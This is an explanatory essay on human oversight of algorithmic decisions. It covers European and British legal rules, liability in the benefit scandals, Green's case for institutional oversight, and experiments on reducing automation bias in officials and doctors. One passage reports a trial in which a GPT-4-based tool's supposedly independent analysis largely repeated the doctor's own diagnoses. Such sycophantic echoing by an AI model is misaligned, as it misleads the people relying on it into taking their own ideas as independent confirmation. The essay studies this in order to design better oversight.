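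The definition is stricter than a bare reference to "solely" automated decisions, since a token signature clearly fails it. But the British Act also loosens the rules for decisions that fail it. An organisation may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. It must then tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. This gives a British office less reason to pretend that an official has examined a case, because it can automate the decision openly. The change also makes it easier to remove officials altogether, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

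### Who pays for the mistake

None of these leading rulings decides whether an official who followed a wrong recommendation must personally compensate the victim. Loomis wanted a new sentence, the Italian teachers challenged their assignments, and the woman in the SCHUFA case wanted information and the deletion of data. American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions, so a defendant's remedy for a sentence that relied too much on a score is an appeal.

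The state paid the settlements in the large benefit scandals. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people accused through MiDAS could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair procedure, and the state settled later that year. The Robodebt claims also ended in settlements. A party may settle because it has the money and wants the case to end, so these settlements do not establish how a court would have divided the blame between managers, vendors and staff.

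Under European law, too, the organisation is the natural defendant. The GDPR lets a person claim compensation from the body that decides why and how to process her data, normally the agency and not the official. National law then determines whether the agency can recover the money from the official. In Italy, the agency generally has to show at least gross negligence, and an official who had no access to the decisive document should have a good defence.

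Vendors are harder to hold liable. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so they would not help a man who lost his housing benefit because of a faulty fraud model. A hospital patient injured because a doctor followed faulty software would have a better chance of compensation. The ministry could sue the vendor if their contract promised a level of accuracy.

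Officials can also face blame and discipline. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the police department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. The investigators had done poor work, but the department had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

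### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks such cases are a predictable result of laws that rely on human oversight. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require oversight to be meaningful. He argues that all three approaches ask people to do something they do badly. A government usually buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were actually correct.

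His second objection would hold even if people were better at checking. A promise of human oversight can make a bad system acceptable, because its owners can praise the machine when they introduce it and point to the human when somebody criticises it. Austria's employment service advertised its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise. When the algorithm became controversial, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Good oversight could even make the problem worse, because a tool that violates people's rights is harder to oppose once officials have removed its obvious errors.

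Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which puts the burden on the agency before it uses the tool:

1. **Justification.** The agency writes a report on whether the tool suits the decision at all, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the tool may be. If officials are to oversee it, the agency must also show that they can. Green suggests laboratory tests with ordinary people first, then tests with the officials who would use the tool, followed by continued monitoring.
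2. **Approval.** The agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for local government is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

A ministry that wanted to use a fraud flag would have to test whether caseworkers with five minutes per file notice that a large deposit was an insurance payout. If they rarely do, the ministry could give them more time and better access, or drop the tool. At present it can deploy the tool and promise that a human will check. Requiring the test would be a clear improvement, because the evidence would exist before anyone lost a benefit, and the report would name the people who judged that evidence good enough.

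The second stage is less reassuring, because an elected body may well approve a harsh system if it is presented as a way to catch cheats. Dutch politicians approved the strict childcare benefit rules. The tests in the first stage have the usual limits of laboratory experiments, so Green's monitoring requirement matters, but only if somebody has the power to withdraw approval when the results get worse.

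### What a human contact point still secures

There is also a case for human involvement even if officials are bad at catching a machine's mistakes. A claimant needs somebody who can give her reasons, listen to her reply and change the decision, and that person does not have to predict fraud better than the model. If the man whose benefit stopped brings a letter from his insurer, the official only has to read it and realise that the deposit was not wages. We can infer little about whether officials can do this from the evidence that people judge predictions badly.

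Green answers that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom do not know about the right or cannot afford to use it. Suppose an office wrongly suspends 300 people a month, 30 of them object, and the reviewer puts 27 of those cases right. The right helps those 27 people, but the other 273 remain wrongly suspended. In Robodebt, tribunals corrected an even smaller share of the debts.

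The two proposals address different failures, and an office could adopt both. Tests before adoption can reveal that a model often misreads insurance payouts. A contact point can handle explanations nobody foresaw, and a run of similar complaints may alert the office to a fault its tests missed.

The timing of the conversation also matters. Article 22 guarantees the right to obtain human intervention and to contest a decision, but it does not generally require an office to ask questions before it acts. If the caseworker had to ask the man about the deposit before suspending his benefit, he could send the insurer's letter while he could still pay his rent.

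## What makes people check before they agree?

Warning people that a machine can be wrong may do little to make them check it, as Skitka's study of flight students showed. Researchers have since tested stronger measures, including delays, explanations, confidence ratings and a duty to justify one's decisions. Any of these may lead people to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice, and rejecting right advice matters more when the tool is accurate. An office needs to know the size of both effects, but several of the experiments measured only one.

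### Steps that force people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses to rule out a second diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI made a suggestion and explained it, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

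Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked out the ingredient.

| | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 42% | 49% | – |
| **Suggestion shown at once** | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| **Suggestion with a forcing step** | 57% | 27% | 48% |

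The forcing steps made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but their overall score hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. These figures imply that they were about 67 percent accurate on those meals, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. With a tool that is wrong in only 2 percent of files, the same two changes would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. This is a rough projection from a quiz about food, but it shows why a measure that looks good in an experiment where the AI is often wrong could do harm in an office where it rarely is.

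Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three steps. A button may work as well as a written answer, though each group was too small to confirm this. The 30-second wait on each file would add about 20 minutes to the day of an official who handles 40 files.

They also report that people disliked the designs that worked best. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for dislike is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, but trusting people may check less under any design.

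*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns in its review of earlier work that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse.

Online workers may also be a poor guide to professionals, because they earn more by finishing quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker signs of it.

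### Doctors who answer first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of advice on 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other answered first. The AI then compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticised each diagnosis.

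Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary reference sources, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI and 85 percent when they saw the AI first. The difference between 82 and 85 percent could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 723 for those who answered first and followed the instructions throughout.

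This seems to be only weak evidence against recording one's own judgement first, because the researchers did not plant any errors and the model alone averaged 87 percent. With an adviser that good, a doctor who defers more will usually score better, so the trial provides little evidence about how the order affects decisions when the advice is wrong. In another experiment, reanalysed by Schoeffer and colleagues, giving a first answer led to worse final decisions, which is a further reason not to assume that answering first always helps.

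The doctors who answered first did not seem to mind doing so. Ninety-eight percent enjoyed working with the tool, and 95 percent said they would use it in their daily work. When they revised their answers, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Answering first had a less obvious drawback, because the AI could see the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent where the AI went first. A doctor may take such agreement as confirmation when the model has only repeated her own ideas.

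An office could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the person's answer, and showing the model's result only after the person has answered. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* similarly proposes that the doctor and the model each record a preliminary judgement before they share one, but presents this as an untested idea.

### Explanations that people can check

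An explanation should help because a bad reason can reveal a bad answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone who had the AI's help saw how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

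On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent, so explanations added nothing overall. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations led people to agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

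The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. But participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which officials seldom do.

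In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggest that many explanations fail because reading them takes as much work as doing the task. They asked people to find the right exit from a maze with the help of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw a highlighted route to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

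The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. Tracing the route was much easier than solving a maze that size. In further experiments, the benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when a right answer earned them more money.

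In a maze, though, the explanation proves the answer, because an exit is right if the route given reaches it without crossing a wall. An official can't check a fraud score this way using a list of the factors behind it, because a factor such as "large deposit" is true whether the money came from wages or from an insurer. She could check it quickly if the screen opened the bank statement at the line naming the payer.

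A link to a source may not be enough, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent when they used answers from a language model that cited its sources. The study also used the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, which cover cases where the person and the machine initially disagree.

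| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No cited source supported the answer** | 34% | 8% |
| **At least one cited source supported it** | 77% | 65% |

With a supporting source, doctors followed the model much more often but distinguished less well between its right and wrong answers. The gap between the two columns shrank from 26 points to 12. The citations were not randomly assigned, and the doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, so those who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. A genuine source can also fail to apply to the patient. Similarly, an official who follows a link needs to check both that the document exists and that it settles the claimant's case.

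*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Showing how unsure the machine is

A confidence figure could direct people's attention to the cases that most need it, and some of Bansal's participants used it this way. Of the 90 who mentioned the figure when describing how they had worked, 24 had a cut-off, usually above 80 percent, beyond which they trusted the AI more.

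An official who signs every file with a confidence score above 85 percent saves time, but she depends on the scores being accurate. If the machine reports 90 percent confidence in 100 files and is right in only 70, she will pass 30 errors when she expected about ten. Even if the scores are accurate, she will stop looking for mistakes in the files with the highest scores.

Knowing that the AI is unsure doesn't give people the right answer. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that supported only the AI's answer when it was confident and also gave the case for the alternative when it was not. People agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Buçinca's participants also did no better when they saw a note that the AI was unsure.

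A recent trial with doctors had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 doctors with AI training, who could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating (red, amber or green) produced by three language models from different families.

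Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues also made doctors doubt good recommendations. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

The method also depends on the other models detecting the mistake. They may be better at finding errors that a researcher has inserted than errors that all language models tend to make. If they share the error, the light turns green beside a wrong answer, and the doctor can defer to the check as well as to the original answer.

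### Training and planted errors

Doctors with general training in AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70 percent chose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received flawed recommendations scored about 14 points lower than those who received sound ones. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of flawed recommendations.

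People may learn more from seeing a machine make mistakes than from being told about them. Adensamer and colleagues describe a 2008 laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which an aid that had worked well began to give faulty advice about technical breakdowns. All the participants checked the advice too little, to some extent. The experimenters had let some of them see the aid fail during training, and these people checked its advice more thoroughly, though not enough to rule out mistakes.

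Planting files with wrong recommendations can reveal whether an official checks them. If the office then showed her the ones she missed, it could also remind her that the tool can be wrong. Airport security already does something similar, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. In a benefits office, this should counteract the trust that builds up when a tool is right for months, though this effect has not yet been established among benefits officials.

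An official who handles 800 files a month would spend little more than 1 percent of her time on ten planted ones. But if the tool is wrong in 16 of the 800, the ten planted errors would raise the error rate she sees from 2 percent to 3.2 percent, and she may start to reject good advice. The office should therefore tell her the tool's real error rate. It must also make sure that no decision on a planted file reaches a claimant.

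### Having to justify the decision

People who expect to explain themselves have a reason to look at the evidence first. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used a simulated flight task. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the others.

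The result did not fully carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes in a computerised cockpit, and imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have added little because professional pilots already feel so responsible.

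Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that researchers have studied accountability mostly between people and little between people and automation. Accountability can also backfire, because an official whose supervisor likes agreement will learn to agree. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite earlier evidence that people may decide worse when they try to anticipate what somebody else wants.

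It therefore matters what the official has to justify. If her supervisor asks only whether the decision turned out well, she can blame the score when it did not. She can't do this if she has to say which documents she read and why they supported the decision, and she is at fault for not reading the file even when the result is right. In terms of the blame threshold, this increases the blame for following advice blindly without punishing an official who examined the case and still got it wrong.

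### What an office can change

Most of the organisational measures below are proposals supported by indirect evidence. They are harder to test than a button on a screen, because researchers would have to persuade whole offices to work in different ways for months.

The proposal to ask for reasons for agreeing with the AI, as well as for overriding it, has some indirect support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. But this does not show that having to write reasons makes anyone read the file. To discourage pasted answers, the form could include a field where the official names the document that decided the case, so that a supervisor can check it.

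An office could protect officials who override advice by promising not to discipline them if the override proves wrong, provided they recorded a reason based on the file. Requiring a reason would help guard against careless overrides. Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that judges respond when a policy shifts the blame, but that policy encouraged them to follow advice, so the study can't show how many good or bad overrides such a promise would produce.

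More time for each file makes checking possible, but officials may use it to clear a backlog. Raising the allowance from 12 minutes to 15 also cuts an official's day from 40 files to 32, so the office needs 25 percent more staff for the same work. The office could instead reserve extra time for proposals that would take money away from someone. If there are four of these among the 40 files, an extra 15 minutes for each adds one hour a day.

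Officials could use that time better if they knew the tool's typical mistakes. Adensamer and colleagues mention a proposal by Zweig, Fischer and Lischka for "instruction leaflets", like those that come with medicines, which would list a system's data, assumptions, intended uses and known side effects. An official who reads that a system "often mistakes insurance payouts for wages" knows what to look for, unlike one who reads only a general warning about bias.

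An independent auditor can decide a random sample of finished files again before seeing the tool's recommendation or the official's decision. If she sees them first, she may defer to them too. Small samples are of little use when errors are rare. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 150 has about a 5 percent chance. At 12 minutes a file, the larger sample takes 30 hours.

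An audit can also find faults in the tool that officials correct case by case without noticing a pattern, as the Pennsylvania hotline staff did. The researchers' comparison of scores there is evidence that audits can detect errors, but not that they make officials more careful.

An office can withhold the tool's recommendation in a random share of cases and have officials decide alone. The Dane County bail trial did this with a judge, so it can be done even in a court. Comparing the two groups of cases shows how the tool changes decisions. Deciding some cases alone may also help staff keep the skills they need to catch the tool's mistakes, although the trial did not test that.

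The drawback is that some people may get a worse decision so that the office can learn. Suppose officials are wrong in 10 percent of files on their own and in 4 percent with the tool. Withholding the tool's recommendation in 50 files would then lead to about three extra errors. The office could avoid most of this harm by showing the official the recommendation after she records her decision but before the decision takes effect, and asking a second official to settle any disagreement.
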